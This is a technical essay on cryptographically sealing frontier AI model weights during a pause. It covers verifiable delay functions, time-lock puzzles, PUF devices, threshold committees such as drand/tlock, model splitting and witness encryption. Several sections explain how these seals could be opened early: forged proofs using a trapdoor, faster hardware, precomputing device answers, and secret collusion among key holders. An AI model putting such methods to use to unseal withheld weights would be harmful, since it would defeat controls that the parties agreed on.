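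4. The verifier computes r = 2^t mod ℓ, which takes very few steps, and checks that π^ℓ × x^r leaves the remainder y modulo n.

The check works because π^ℓ × x^r = x^(qℓ + r), and qℓ + r is 2^t.

In the toy example from the previous section, x = 2, t = 10, n = 253 and y = 71. Suppose the hash selects the prime 7. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, the proof is π = 2^146 mod 253 = 31. The verifier computes 31^7 mod 253 = 81, multiplies by 2^2 to get 324, and subtracts 253 to get 71, which equals y.

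This saves nothing for ten squarings, but for the 80 trillion squarings of LCS35, a verifier using a 256-bit prime would need roughly a thousand multiplications. The solver has more to do, because q is almost t bits long and has to be worked through by long division. Unlike the squarings, the solver can divide that work among processors if it has saved enough intermediate values.

To get a wrong y accepted, a cheat must find a number whose ℓ-th power is y divided by x^r. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible without φ(n), but anyone who knows φ(n) can do it easily. In the toy example, φ(n) = 220 and the prime is again 7. Raising a number to the 63rd power undoes raising it to the 7th, because 7 × 63 = 441 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 220. A cheat who wants to claim that y = 100 divides 100 by x^r, which is 4, and computes 25^63 mod 253 = 49. The verifier then calculates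 49^7 × 4 mod 253 = 100 and accepts the false answer. The other parties therefore can't rely on a proof from a developer that created n and may have kept p and q. They would need a jointly generated n or another number system with no known trapdoor.

Pietrzak (2019) proves the same claim by repeatedly halving it. The solver publishes the midpoint, which in the toy example is 81, the value after five squarings. That leaves two shorter claims, that five squarings turn 2 into 81 and that five more turn 81 into 71. A random number, say 3, is used to merge them into one. The new starting point is 2^3 × 81, which leaves a remainder of 142, and the new end point is 81^3 × 71, which leaves 144. Five squarings turn 142 into 144, as the merged claim requires. If either original claim were false, the merged claim would almost certainly be false too. The solver and verifier keep halving until the verifier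 can check the remaining claim directly. For up to 2^40 squarings with a 2,048-bit n, Pietrzak's proof takes about 10 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for Wesolowski's. Pietrzak's proof relies on a weaker assumption than Wesolowski's, and computing it is 8,000 times faster than solving the puzzle, even on one processor.

### Uses in a seal

The simplest use of these proofs is catching errors. An official solver could prove each month that its latest value follows from the previous month's. If a check failed, the operators would go back to the last good value and lose at most a month of work. Over two years, Wesolowski's method would produce 24 proofs totalling about 6 kilobytes.

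The parties could also use these proofs as progress reports, but publishing them would help a thief who has a copy of the sealed file. Anyone who sees the month-12 value can continue from there and save a year of computing. The final value is even more sensitive, because anyone can subtract it from the published lock to get the sealing key. The operators could show the intermediate values only to inspectors, but if every official solver then failed, nobody outside could take over without starting again.

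A separate VDF could provide public evidence that a delay has passed. On the day the pause begins, the parties would derive x from something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing stock prices. If someone later published y with a valid proof, it would show that a machine had done t squarings since that day. Custodians, or a chip holding part of the sealing key, could require such a proof before releasing anything.

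But like a time-lock puzzle, the proof measures work rather than time. Boneh and colleagues call a similar use, proving the age of a blockchain's history, "fragile". Lottery organisers can guard against an attacker whose hardware is ten times faster than expected by making the delay ten times longer. This wouldn't work for a pause, because a longer delay would hold up the official solver too. A secret machine with that advantage could therefore produce evidence of a two-year delay in 73 days. Human custodians can check a calendar, so a VDF clock would be more useful to a chip that can't rely on its owner for the correct date.

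*Continuous Verifiable Delay Functions*, by Ephraim, Freitag and colleagues, describes a function that repeats one small step. Anyone can check the result after any number of steps, in a time that hardly depends on that number. A helper in one country could run the computation for a while and pass its current state to a helper in another, who would check it and continue without having to trust the first. This would suit a pause with many parties. But monthly Wesolowski proofs provide much of the same benefit, since a new helper would have to check at most 24 proofs and repeat at most a month of work.

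### How much faster an attacker could be

The Chia blockchain regularly uses VDFs. Chia Network's *Timelord Architecture* describes machines that use their fastest processor core for squaring while other threads build the proofs. They square in a class group, a number system that has no secret factors for anyone to erase, though its security assumptions are less well studied. Chia Network's *We're Going to Ludicrous Speed* (2023) gives a speed of about 260,000 steps a second for the fastest ordinary machines and forecasts 800,000 to 1,000,000 for the company's custom chips, which would make them three to four times as fast. Chia Network (2024) reported that buyers had received the chips and that many were running them.

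Designs for squaring modulo n have also improved quickly. The VDF Alliance, an industry group, held a contest to speed up squaring on FPGAs, starting from the Öztürk design that Cryptophage had used on LCS35. According to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019), five teams submitted ten designs, and the best cut the time per squaring from 50 nanoseconds to 28.6. A puzzle set to take two years on the starting design would have opened in under 14 months on the winning one.

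Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* explains much of the speed. The circuit splits a 1,024-bit number into 64 words of 16 bits and gives each word a spare bit, so when it adds up the parts of a product, a carry has to reach only the neighbouring word instead of travelling the length of the number. This parallelism makes each squaring faster but doesn't reduce the number of squarings.

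Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, made the most ambitious attempt to limit an attacker's advantage. Its developers wanted a VDF to stop participants from biasing the random numbers that decide who proposes new blocks. Their first plan used squaring modulo an n that participants would generate jointly using Diogenes, the protocol described in the previous section. CoinDesk reported that, during an audit, the security company ZenGo found an attack that let anyone who observed the protocol's messages learn the secret. It was the second vulnerability ZenGo had found in the design. Ethereum did not yet rely on the protocol, but if a pause used an n generated with such a flaw, anyone who had observed the messages could open the model immediately.

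Ethereum's researchers then turned to MinRoot, a function that Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari proposed in *MinRoot* (2022), along with bounties for research on attacks. Each round computes a fifth root modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which takes about 254 successive squarings to find but only a few multiplications to check. The designers claimed that even an attacker with 2^128 processors could not compute MinRoot more than twice as fast as an honest user. Supranational built a chip that finished a round in 230 nanoseconds, or about 0.9 nanoseconds per squaring.

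Biryukov and colleagues disproved that claim using the fact that the fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots. An attacker computes the roots of many small primes in advance. To find the root of a new number x, each of the attacker's processors multiplies x by the fifth power of a different random number and tests whether the result factors entirely into small primes. When one does, the attacker multiplies the known roots of those primes together and divides by the random number. The following table gives some of their estimates for a 256-bit prime, where one unit of time is roughly one multiplication.

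| Processors | Memory | Time for one root | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 256 | 1 |
| 2^25 (34 million) | 2^40 | 68 | 3.7 |
| 2^29 (540 million) | 2^40 | 13 | 20 |
| 2^54.5 (25 quadrillion) | none | 6 | 42 |

A processor here means a circuit about the size of one multiplier, so 34 million of them is less hardware than it sounds. The estimates ignore the time the processors need to communicate, however, and Biryukov and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. But Supranational had told them that better layout, newer manufacturing and other engineering could make its own chip up to three times as fast, so the factor-of-two limit looked doubtful even without the new mathematics.

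The basic attack came out of a three-day workshop. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues concluded for the Ethereum Foundation that cryptographers don't yet know which attacks to look for when designing VDFs, and advised against using them within Ethereum for now. A reader replied that the cryptographer Dan Bernstein had argued years earlier that parallel arithmetic on small remainders could speed up the computation of all VDF designs. Repeated squaring modulo n is older and better studied than MinRoot, but a seal based on it would still depend on a limit to how fast anyone can perform each squaring. To keep a model sealed for at least two years and open it within three, the parties would have to be confident that no attacker was more than one and a half times as fast as the official solver, and the evidence from custom hardware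 doesn't support that confidence.

### Tying the delay to a device

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (July 2026), the device-based scheme from the previous section, tries to avoid this race. Every solver has to query a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that answers numerical challenges. In principle, nobody can build another device that gives the same answers or write software that predicts them. To make a puzzle, the creator repeats the following steps for many rounds.

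1. Pick a secret whole number k below some limit B, with smaller numbers more likely.
2. Hash k together with the round number to get a challenge.
3. Put the challenge to the device and publish its answer.

The solver tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, running each challenge on the same device, until the response matches the published one closely enough. The key is a hash of the secret numbers from all the rounds. Noise in the circuit makes its responses vary by about 2%, so extra error-correcting data allows for a few failed rounds.

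This is a search through possible keys, like Merkle's puzzle in the previous section, but it avoids that puzzle's two main faults. A thousand computers can't divide the search, because there is only one device and it answers one challenge at a time. Luck also matters much less, because short and long searches average out over thousands of rounds.

The researchers tested the design on an FPGA. Puzzles with 100 rounds took about 11 minutes to solve, and puzzles with 1,000 rounds, each of them longer, took 8.5 hours. Ten puzzles with 3,000 rounds averaged just over 26 hours, and the number of queries typically varied by less than 2%. The longest puzzle, with 6,000 rounds, took 126 seconds to make and 7 days and 3.5 hours to solve, but the researchers ran it only once. A two-year seal would need a puzzle that takes about a hundred times as long to solve.

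For a sealed model, tying the puzzle to one device has a clear advantage over software, because a thief who copied the ciphertext and the puzzle could not secretly run the computation elsewhere. The parties could keep the device in a jointly guarded vault and see who was using it. Faster chips developed during the pause would not bring the release date forward.

In return, the parties would have to trust the device's manufacturer. The delay depends partly on a setting for how many clock cycles each measurement takes. A manufacturer that left a way to change that setting, or an intruder who got through the enclosure, could open the seal early. The manufacturer might also have queried the device before handing it over. The seven-day puzzle has 6,000 rounds with 30,000 possible numbers in each, which makes 180 million possible challenges. At the measured rate of about 16 milliseconds per query,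 someone who knew the hashing rule in advance could record every answer in just over a month and then solve the puzzle almost immediately. The parties could prevent this by adding a fresh random label to the hash on the day of sealing, which the design allows. The creator still learns the key while making the puzzle, so the developer would have to prove that it had erased the key, just as with p and q.

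A harder problem is whether the circuit is unpredictable, because anyone who can train a software model to imitate it no longer needs the device. The tested circuit behaves like a slower version of a known type, the XOR arbiter PUF, and four of the five researchers had published an attack on that type in 2025. The researchers present the prototype only as a test of timing and error correction, and describe resistance to machine-learning attacks as an open problem.

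A device can also fail. PUFs become noisier with age, and over a decade the noise might exceed what the error correction can repair. Nobody can copy the device, so a backup would require the parties to lock the same sealing key separately on several devices, and a flaw in any one of them could then open the model early. Wu and colleagues suggest another kind of backup in their design for cryptocurrency payments, where a secure chip gives its owner a time-lock puzzle containing the chip's secret key, so the owner can eventually recover the money if the chip breaks. A similar backup for a sealed model, using a software puzzle set to take much longer than the device, would protect the owner against permanent loss, but a thief could copy the puzzle and start solving it on the first day.

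## Committees that release a key at a set date

A committee can replace the long computation by holding secrets that would decrypt the weights and releasing them on the agreed date. The timing then doesn't depend on the speed of anyone's chips. Rivest and colleagues recommended such agents for precise timing in their 1996 paper, and explained in its second half how the agents could work.

An agent's main job is to publish a new secret value at regular intervals, say every hour. Someone who wants to lock a key until a certain date asks the agent to encrypt it under the secret for that date, which the agent hasn't published yet. The agent returns the result and doesn't need to store the request. This improves on May's proposal, in which agents had to store something for every user. Anyone can use a published secret to compute all the earlier ones, but none of the later ones, so a user who misses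 the opening date needs only the latest value.

In another version, the agent publishes a list of public keys in advance, one for each future date, and releases each matching private key when its date arrives. Users can then encrypt without contacting the agent, though the list is long. Rivest and colleagues estimated that one key a day for fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes.

An agent could still sell secrets before their release dates or go out of business. The proposed solution was to split the key among several agents, so that a few dishonest ones couldn't open the file early and the file could still be opened on time if a few were missing.

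### Splitting a key

Adi Shamir, one of the three authors, had published the standard method for splitting a secret among several holders in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. To split a secret so that any three of five holders can recover it, a dealer picks a random parabola whose value at zero is the secret and gives each holder a different point on it.

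For a toy example, let the secret be 42 and do all the arithmetic modulo 101. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 17 and 8, and forms

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x² mod 101.

The five shares are f(1) = 67, f(2) = 7, f(3) = 64, f(4) = 36 and f(5) = 24.

Any three holders can recover f(0). Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which is 201 − 21 + 64 = 244, or 42 modulo 101. Holders 2, 3 and 4 compute 6f(2) − 8f(3) + 3f(4), which is −362, also 42 modulo 101. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can calculate them.

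Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the secret. For each of the 101 possible secrets, exactly one curve of this kind passes through their two points, so every secret remains as likely as before. This is true however much computing power they have, so secret sharing is one of the few parts of a seal that need no hardness assumption. For a real sealing key, the dealer would use a prime slightly larger than 2^256, and each share would be about as long as the key.

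### Opening early and blocking for good

If any k of n holders can open a seal, any k of them can collude to open it early. If n − k + 1 holders lose or destroy their shares, only k − 1 shares remain and the seal can never be opened. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so a committee of a given size can only make early opening harder by making permanent loss easier.

The table below compares three committees. The last two columns assume, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others.

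| Committee | Holders who can open early | Holders who can block for good | Chance of early opening | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | under one in a billion | 30% |

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because holders that run the same software can lose their shares to the same bug, and one government can pressure every holder in its territory. Still, requiring every holder's share looks like a bad choice unless the parties would much rather lose the model than see it opened early.

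The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic body for cryptographers, used the Helios voting system to encrypt the ballots in its 2025 board election. It divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could learn how anyone had voted. One trustee lost his share, and nobody could count the votes. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

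Heise online's *WTF* noted that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reported that the association would require only two of the three keys in future and that the trustee had resigned.

One election is too little evidence to show how often people lose keys. But these trustees were specialists, and they had to keep their keys for little more than a month of voting. A committee guarding a model for two years would have far more time to make the same mistake. The association could also ask its members to vote again, whereas a developer that lost its sealing key would have to retrain the model.

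### Encrypting to a future signature

A committee that splits each sealing key has to do some work for every new seal. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a scheme that requires no extra work from the committee, which doesn't need to know that the seal exists. The scheme uses the drand network, which is run by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations.

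The operators jointly sign the number of each round. Nobody can predict the signatures, but anyone can work out years in advance which round number the operators will sign at a given time. tlock uses the round number as a public key and the operators' signature on it as the private key. It relies on identity-based encryption, a method Boneh and Franklin published in 2001, in which any piece of text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and an authority with a master secret issues the matching private key. A single public key for the network covers every future round, so tlock doesn't need the long list of keys in the 1996 proposal.

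Tlock uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. Given a point G and a multiple sG, there is no known practical way to find s with an ordinary computer. An operation called a pairing combines two points and turns their multipliers into an exponent: e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab).

1. The operators run a joint computation that gives each of them a share sᵢ of a secret number s. None of them ever sees s itself. They publish the network's public key, P = sG.
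2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random sealing key K, chooses a future round ρ, and hashes the round number to a point H(ρ).
3. The developer picks a random value σ and computes r by hashing σ and K together. It then publishes U = rG, V = σ ⊕ h(e(P, H(ρ))^r) and Y = K ⊕ h′(σ), where h and h′ are hash functions, and erases K, σ and r.
4. When round ρ arrives, each operator publishes a partial signature, sᵢH(ρ). Anyone can combine k of these into the full signature, π = sH(ρ).
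5. Anyone who has the file computes e(U, π), uses its hash to recover σ from V, and uses σ to recover K from Y. Recomputing r and checking that U = rG shows whether anyone has tampered with the lock.

The last step works because the developer and the opener compute the same value. The developer computes e(P, H(ρ))^r = e(sG, H(ρ))^r, and the opener computes e(rG, sH(ρ)). Both equal e(G, H(ρ))^(rs). If s were 42 and r were 5, both would equal e(G, H(ρ))^210.

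Combining the partial signatures works like recovering a shared secret. In a three-of-five network, holders 1, 2 and 3 would compute 3π₁ − 3π₂ + π₃, with the same multipliers as in the toy example. They recover only the signature, so s stays hidden and the other rounds stay locked.

In tests by Gailly and colleagues, an ordinary desktop processor locked 539 keys a second, and a sealed model needs only one.

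### The network as it stands

tlock now uses a drand network called quicknet. Romailler (2023), in *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, says it launched on 23 August 2023 and has a three-second interval between rounds. Quicknet swaps the two kinds of point in the original design, which cuts each signature to 48 bytes and leaves the logic unchanged. A developer can convert a date to a round number with one subtraction and one division. To open at the start of 1 January 2029, Universal Time, they would encrypt to round 56,372,212. The network was still in use in December 2026, when the prize-draw website *Random winners anyone can check* scheduled a draw for round 34,468,412, on 2 December.

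The League's membership keeps changing. When Gailly and colleagues wrote their paper, it had 23 nodes, and 13 had to sign. Romailler gives a threshold of 12 out of 22 for October 2023. The latest dated count is 20 nodes with a threshold of 11, from the March talk *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025). The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya joined a few months later, according to Randamu (2025), the company that looks after drand. Two undated pages give different numbers of organisations, with 15 in drand's *Join us as a partner!* and 18 in Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*.

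With 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, any 11 nodes could open every file early, and any 10 could stop the network. Some organisations run several nodes, so it might take fewer organisations than nodes to do either. According to drand, quicknet started with 18 organisations running 22 nodes. At the threshold of 12 that Romailler reports, the eight organisations with the most nodes could have opened every file early.

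### Sealing a model with tlock

The great advantage of tlock for a pause is that it ties release to a date. Nobody has to pay for a solver or estimate the speed of future hardware, and secret chips give a rival no advantage. If an attack or a fault takes too many nodes offline, the network stops signing until they recover and then catches up on the rounds it missed, so the seal still opens, but late.

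Once the committee releases its key, anyone with a copy of the file can open it, as with a time-lock puzzle, and not even the developer can prevent this. Gailly and colleagues suggest that users who want only one recipient encrypt the message to that recipient's ordinary public key before applying the timelock. The owner of a sealed model could do the same with K, but would lose the model if it lost its private key during the pause.

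Collusion is a more serious problem because it may leave no trace. Eleven operators could open a model early by sending each other their partial signatures for the relevant round and combining them on a laptop, while their nodes kept running as usual. Bonneau describes attacks on such networks as "invisible" and warns that a network cannot recover from one, because whoever has enough shares can compute every future signature. The other parties to the pause might not find out until someone started using the model.

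The League has a good record, but mostly with much lower stakes. Members run their nodes for free, and the uses the drand project suggests for timelock encryption include sealed bids, quizzes and turn-based games. An operator that is honest when little is at stake might still obey a secret order from its government to help decrypt a frontier model early. The members would also have had no say in this use of their network, since anyone can encrypt to a future round without asking them. The parties to a pause could avoid this by running their own network with the same open-source software, but they would have to agree on who sits on the committee.

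The threshold also protects a seal only if the software enforces it. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw in drand from June 2024 until February 2025 that could have allowed a single rogue operator to remove the others from the group, lower the threshold and recover the network's secret. A League member reported the flaw, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says the developers know that nobody exploited it on any major network, because removing members would have been obvious to everyone. That seems reasonable for this particular flaw. Outside experts had audited that version's cryptographic changes, but the flaw was in the surrounding code.

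A large committee doesn't always protect against a single member. In May 2026, one of the more than 100 operators of THORChain, a cryptocurrency network, took about $10.7 million from a jointly controlled vault, as Peterson (2026) reports in *One bad node*. A researcher showed that outdated software might have allowed the operator to reconstruct the key gradually during normal signing, without anyone noticing, but he stressed that this didn't prove how the theft had happened. THORChain uses a different signature scheme from drand, and Peterson lists networks using drand's type of signature as unaffected by this kind of attack.

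### A date that nobody can move

The parties to a pause could not, on their own, postpone the opening of a file locked with tlock. The League will sign the round when it arrives, because lotteries and blockchains depend on that signature. To extend the pause, the parties would have to persuade at least ten of the 20 operators to interrupt a public service and never sign that round.

A committee set up for the pause could have more discretion. Gailly and colleagues point out that a network can sign any text, including a description of a condition, and that users can encrypt to that text in advance. The parties could split K into two halves, locking one to a date and the other to the sentence "The parties have agreed to end the pause". The model would stay sealed until the date had passed and the committee had signed the sentence. The pause could then be extended, but the committee could also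 withhold its signature indefinitely. The pause could end early only if the operators were willing to sign the round ahead of time.

### When the network closes

The League has already closed one network that people could use for timelock encryption. It launched fastnet on 1 March 2023 and soon discovered that the network's signatures did not comply with a technical standard. The signatures were incompatible with other software, though still secure. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, explains that running both fastnet and its replacement, quicknet, would have increased the load on the nodes by 90%. The members voted to replace fastnet and shut it down that December.

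They planned to delete their shares at that point, after which nobody could open files locked to a later date. Romailler advised developers to tell their users to encrypt such files again. The League couldn't warn users because it has no way of knowing who they are. Nobody could have re-encrypted a properly sealed model, because nobody would have had the key or an unencrypted copy.

The closure took longer than planned, and drand told the remaining users to move by 31 October 2024, 20 months after fastnet launched. If a developer had sealed a model for two years on launch day, it would have been due to open four months after that deadline.

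The wind-down also made early opening easier, because the League planned to reduce the network from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. Users had no influence over this, since anyone who locks a file to a network accepts whatever threshold its operators choose later.

A developer could reduce its dependence on any one network by using the 1996 design, in which the user chooses the agents. It could split K into three shares, any two of which would recover it, and lock each share to the same date on a different network. The file could then still be opened if one network closed, and attackers would have to corrupt two networks to open it early. This would help only if the networks had different operators and ran different software.

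A long seal would depend on contracts and funding as much as on cryptography, because someone would have to be obliged to keep its committee running. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists upkeep for each quarter of 2026 as grant milestones. drand's *announcing randamu* describes the transfer of responsibility for the drand software from Protocol Labs to Randamu. Neither fact suggests that quicknet is about to close.

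### Replacing the holders

Over several years, some holders will leave, lose their shares or have them stolen. A drand test network lost members quickly without any malice. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) reports that the network had 12 members in May 2023 and needed 7 of them to operate. Two members failed to complete the procedure for receiving their shares. Another dropped out after failing to upgrade its software, and a fourth lost its place after it had connection problems and a new employee accidentally overwrote its keys. Nine months after the start, only 8 nodes were working. Connection errors during an upgrade then stopped the network for about 45 minutes. The League's main network had no such outage.

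Holders can prevent this slow decline by refreshing their shares, which changes every share but leaves the secret the same. In the toy example, they would choose a new random curve whose value at zero is 0, such as g(x) = 30x + 5x² mod 101, and add its values to their shares. The first three shares change from 67, 7 and 64 to 1, 87 and 98. The same formula as before gives 3 × 1 − 3 × 87 + 98 = −160, which is still 42 modulo 101. Combining the first holder's old share with the other two holders' new shares gives 38 instead, so a thief has to steal enough shares between one refresh and the next. In practice, the holders generate the new curve jointly so that none of them knows all of it.

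They can also pass the secret to a different group. Each outgoing holder splits its share among the new holders, who combine the pieces they receive into new shares. drand's *Security Model* explains that the new group can have a different size and threshold and need not include any of the old members. The public key stays the same, so files already locked will still open on time. A threshold of the old group and a threshold of the new one must be online and honest during the handover. The committee has to act before fewer than k shares remain, because after that nobody can create new ones.

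Former holders who kept their old shares can still recover the secret after a refresh. drand's nodes reject partial signatures made with old shares, but former members with enough shares from the same period could combine them privately, without the network. If the parties to a ten-year seal replaced a five-of-seven committee completely three times, there would be four groups of seven people, and any five from the same group could open the model if they still had their shares. The three former groups would have promised to delete their shares and would no longer have any formal responsibility for the model. Each share is only a 32-byte number, though, and no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy.

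Bonneau recommends replacing the secret itself from time to time, which would make all the old shares useless. This is sensible for a lottery, which can switch to the new public key. It doesn't work for a sealed file, because the existing lock will open only with a signature made from the old secret. Making a new lock would require K, which nobody should still have by then.

The handover procedure has its own risks. The flaw that McClurg described in 2025 was in the part of the software that manages these handovers. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes an attack in which a dishonest participant could make a shared key permanently unrecoverable in most schemes that use one common method of resharing. drand advises frequent refreshing, which protects well against gradual theft, but something can go wrong at each handover. A committee guarding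 a model would be wise to confirm that the new shares produce valid signatures before anyone deletes the old ones.

*Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) presents a key-generation procedure that can transfer existing shares from one committee to the next. It also separates the parties who contribute to a key from those who will hold it, so for a pause, a large group of states and companies could help create the key while a smaller group held it.

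### Splitting the model instead of the key

A committee could also hold pieces of the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing a neural network's parameters among several parties, so that running the complete model requires everyone's cooperation. The goal was joint control without computing on encrypted data, because the known methods for doing that were too slow for large networks.

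The protection from splitting a model depends on how much training an attacker would need to replace a missing piece. Martic and colleagues tested this by removing parts of trained networks and measuring how much further training restored their performance. They assumed that the attacker had all the training data, or a simulator of the environment the model had learned in. The difficulty of restoring performance depended less on the number of missing parameters than on their type and location. Models that had learned to play games by trial and error were harder to restore than models that classified images. They concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

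Training a frontier model is expensive, but the developer that a seal is meant to keep out would be unusually good at replacing a missing piece of the model, because it has the data, code and chips and knows how the model behaved. Someone with four-fifths of a model may have most of what they need, whereas four of the five shares needed to recover a key reveal nothing about it. If a custodian lost a piece of the model, the parties might be able to repair the model with further training, which would not be an option if they lost too many shares of a key.

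A developer could also apply Shamir's method directly to the weights. As with a split key, a group smaller than the threshold would learn nothing about the model. Rivest and colleagues preferred to share the key because it saves storage. With a three-of-five committee and a two-terabyte model, the five key shares would take up about 160 bytes in total, while five shares of the weights would take up 10 terabytes. An AI developer could easily store that much. There would also be no short key to steal, so a thief would have to take two terabytes from each of three sites. But the holders would have to exchange terabytes of data at every refresh, and they could not use a network like drand to release the model automatically.

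A committee that holds a split key loses control when it releases the key, so splitting the model by layers would be more useful if the parties wanted to keep sharing control after the pause. Each holder could run its own layers and pass the results to the next, so any holder could stop the model at any time. However, the holders would have to send data between sites for every piece of text the model produced.

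## Release on a condition: witness encryption and attested hardware

The parties to a pause might want a model to be unsealed when a particular event happens, such as an agreement that the pause is over, rather than on a fixed date. Whoever or whatever checks whether the event has happened controls the seal. That could be a group of people, a program running on a protected chip, or a mathematical check built into the encryption.

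### What a computer can check

A computer can check whether a signature matches a public key or whether a formal proof is valid, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same answer. But no calculation on data alone can establish that a model is safe, or that a rival has stopped training in a data centre abroad. An encryption scheme can take account of such facts only through a statement that somebody has signed, such as an inspector's certificate of compliance. The computer checks the signature, not whether the certificate is true, so a false certificate with a valid signature would also unlock the model.

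To replace the inspector with a machine-checked proof that the model has some property, the parties would have to write down the exact theorem when they seal the model. Nobody knows a theorem that would establish that a frontier model is safe.

*Time-lock encryption* considers locking a file with information that will be public later, such as next year's stock prices, but rejects the idea because nobody can encrypt with a value that doesn't exist yet. Signatures solve this problem because the signer's public key already exists. If a stock exchange signs its closing prices, a developer could in principle encrypt now to the condition "the exchange has signed a price above 100", but would have to trust the exchange.

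Negative conditions are harder to enforce because the person who wants to open the file supplies the evidence and can leave some out. If a model is set to open on 1 January 2029 unless five governments have signed an extension, that person can withhold the extension, and no check on the remaining evidence will show that it exists. The parties would have to reverse the condition, so that the model opens only if five governments have signed a statement that the pause is over. The model then stays shut if the governments can't agree.

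### Encrypting to a statement

In *Witness Encryption and its Applications*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) asked whether a message could be encrypted so that anyone who solves a crossword or has a short proof of the Goldbach conjecture could read it, without being given a particular key. In their scheme, the sender encrypts the message to a mathematical statement, and anyone with data that proves the statement, called a witness, can decrypt it. The sender doesn't need to know a witness, or even whether the statement is true, and plays no part in decryption. The method works for every statement whose witnesses a computer can check quickly.

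For a pause, each of n parties could publish an ordinary signature key. The developer would encrypt the sealing key K to the statement "there are valid signatures on the word 'release' from at least k of these n parties" and then erase K. Any k such signatures are a witness, so once k parties publish theirs, anyone with the file can open it.

This resembles the committees of the previous section, but the parties hold no shares of the sealing key and don't need to generate anything together. They can use signature keys they already have, even of different types, and combine conditions freely, such as requiring five of seven governments plus two of three inspectors, or all seven governments alone. The risks of secret collusion and lost keys remain the same.

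Garg and colleagues built their first scheme on a puzzle called exact cover, in which the solver is given several subsets of a list and must choose some that together contain every item exactly once. Take a list of four items and the subsets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. The encrypter picks a secret number for each item, say 2, 3, 5 and 7, and masks the message with their product, 210. The encrypter then publishes the product of each subset's numbers, here 6, 35 and 15, in a disguised form that people can multiply but not read. Someone who knows the solution, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, multiplies 6 by 35 and gets 210. The pair {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives 90, because it counts item 2 twice and leaves out item 4.

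The disguise must also prevent division. With the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {3}, the puzzle has no solution, but the published products are 30, 35 and 5, and 30 × 35 ÷ 5 still gives 210. Garg and colleagues therefore needed a multilinear map, which allows many such multiplications but no divisions. Only approximate versions existed, and *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) recounts that attacks later broke several of them.

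### The signatures exist before anyone signs

The basic security definition for witness encryption guarantees that the message stays hidden if the statement is false, meaning that no witness exists. It guarantees nothing if the statement is true but nobody has found a witness yet, which is the case that matters for a pause. Hair and Sahai state this limit in their definition, and *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) remarks that the definition leaves the case out on purpose.

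A statement that valid signatures exist is always true in this sense. A signature is a string of perhaps 64 bytes, and for any working public key at least one such string is a valid signature on "release". That string exists mathematically from the day the party creates its key, even if the party never signs. The statement "there are k valid signatures" is therefore true throughout the pause, so a scheme could satisfy the basic definition and still let anyone open the model on the first day.

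Garg and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to use signatures as decryption keys, and worked around it for signature schemes that allow only one valid signature per message. The encrypter picks a random string r, whose 1s select bits of the signature. The sum of the selected bits is either even or odd. For example, if the signature is 1011 and r is 0110, the selected bits are 0 and 1, so the sum is odd. The encrypter then encrypts the message twice, once to the statement "there is a valid signature whose selected bits have an even sum" and once to the same statement with "odd" in place of "even".

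Only one valid signature exists, so one of the two statements is false, and the basic definition protects the copy encrypted under that statement. An attacker who recovers the message must have got it from the other copy, which reveals whether the sum is odd or even. Repeating this with different choices of r could reveal the whole signature. Breaking the encryption would therefore mean forging a signature, which cryptographers already assume is infeasible.

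Separate signatures from k of n parties don't fit this method, because different groups of k produce different witnesses. A threshold signature like drand's does fit, because the combined signature is the same whichever members contribute. The argument still needs care, because Bellare and Hoang, in *Adaptive Witness Encryption and Asymmetric Password-based Cryptography*, gave a counterexample showing that the original security requirement was too weak for the uses Garg and colleagues had proposed. They introduced a stronger requirement.

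The more general remedy is extractable witness encryption, a stronger notion from 2013 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, including *Overcoming the Worst-Case Curse*. It requires that anyone who can learn something about the message must in effect have a witness. More precisely, a procedure called the extractor must be able to observe a successful attacker and output a witness. The model then can't be opened without k signatures, provided nobody can forge them.

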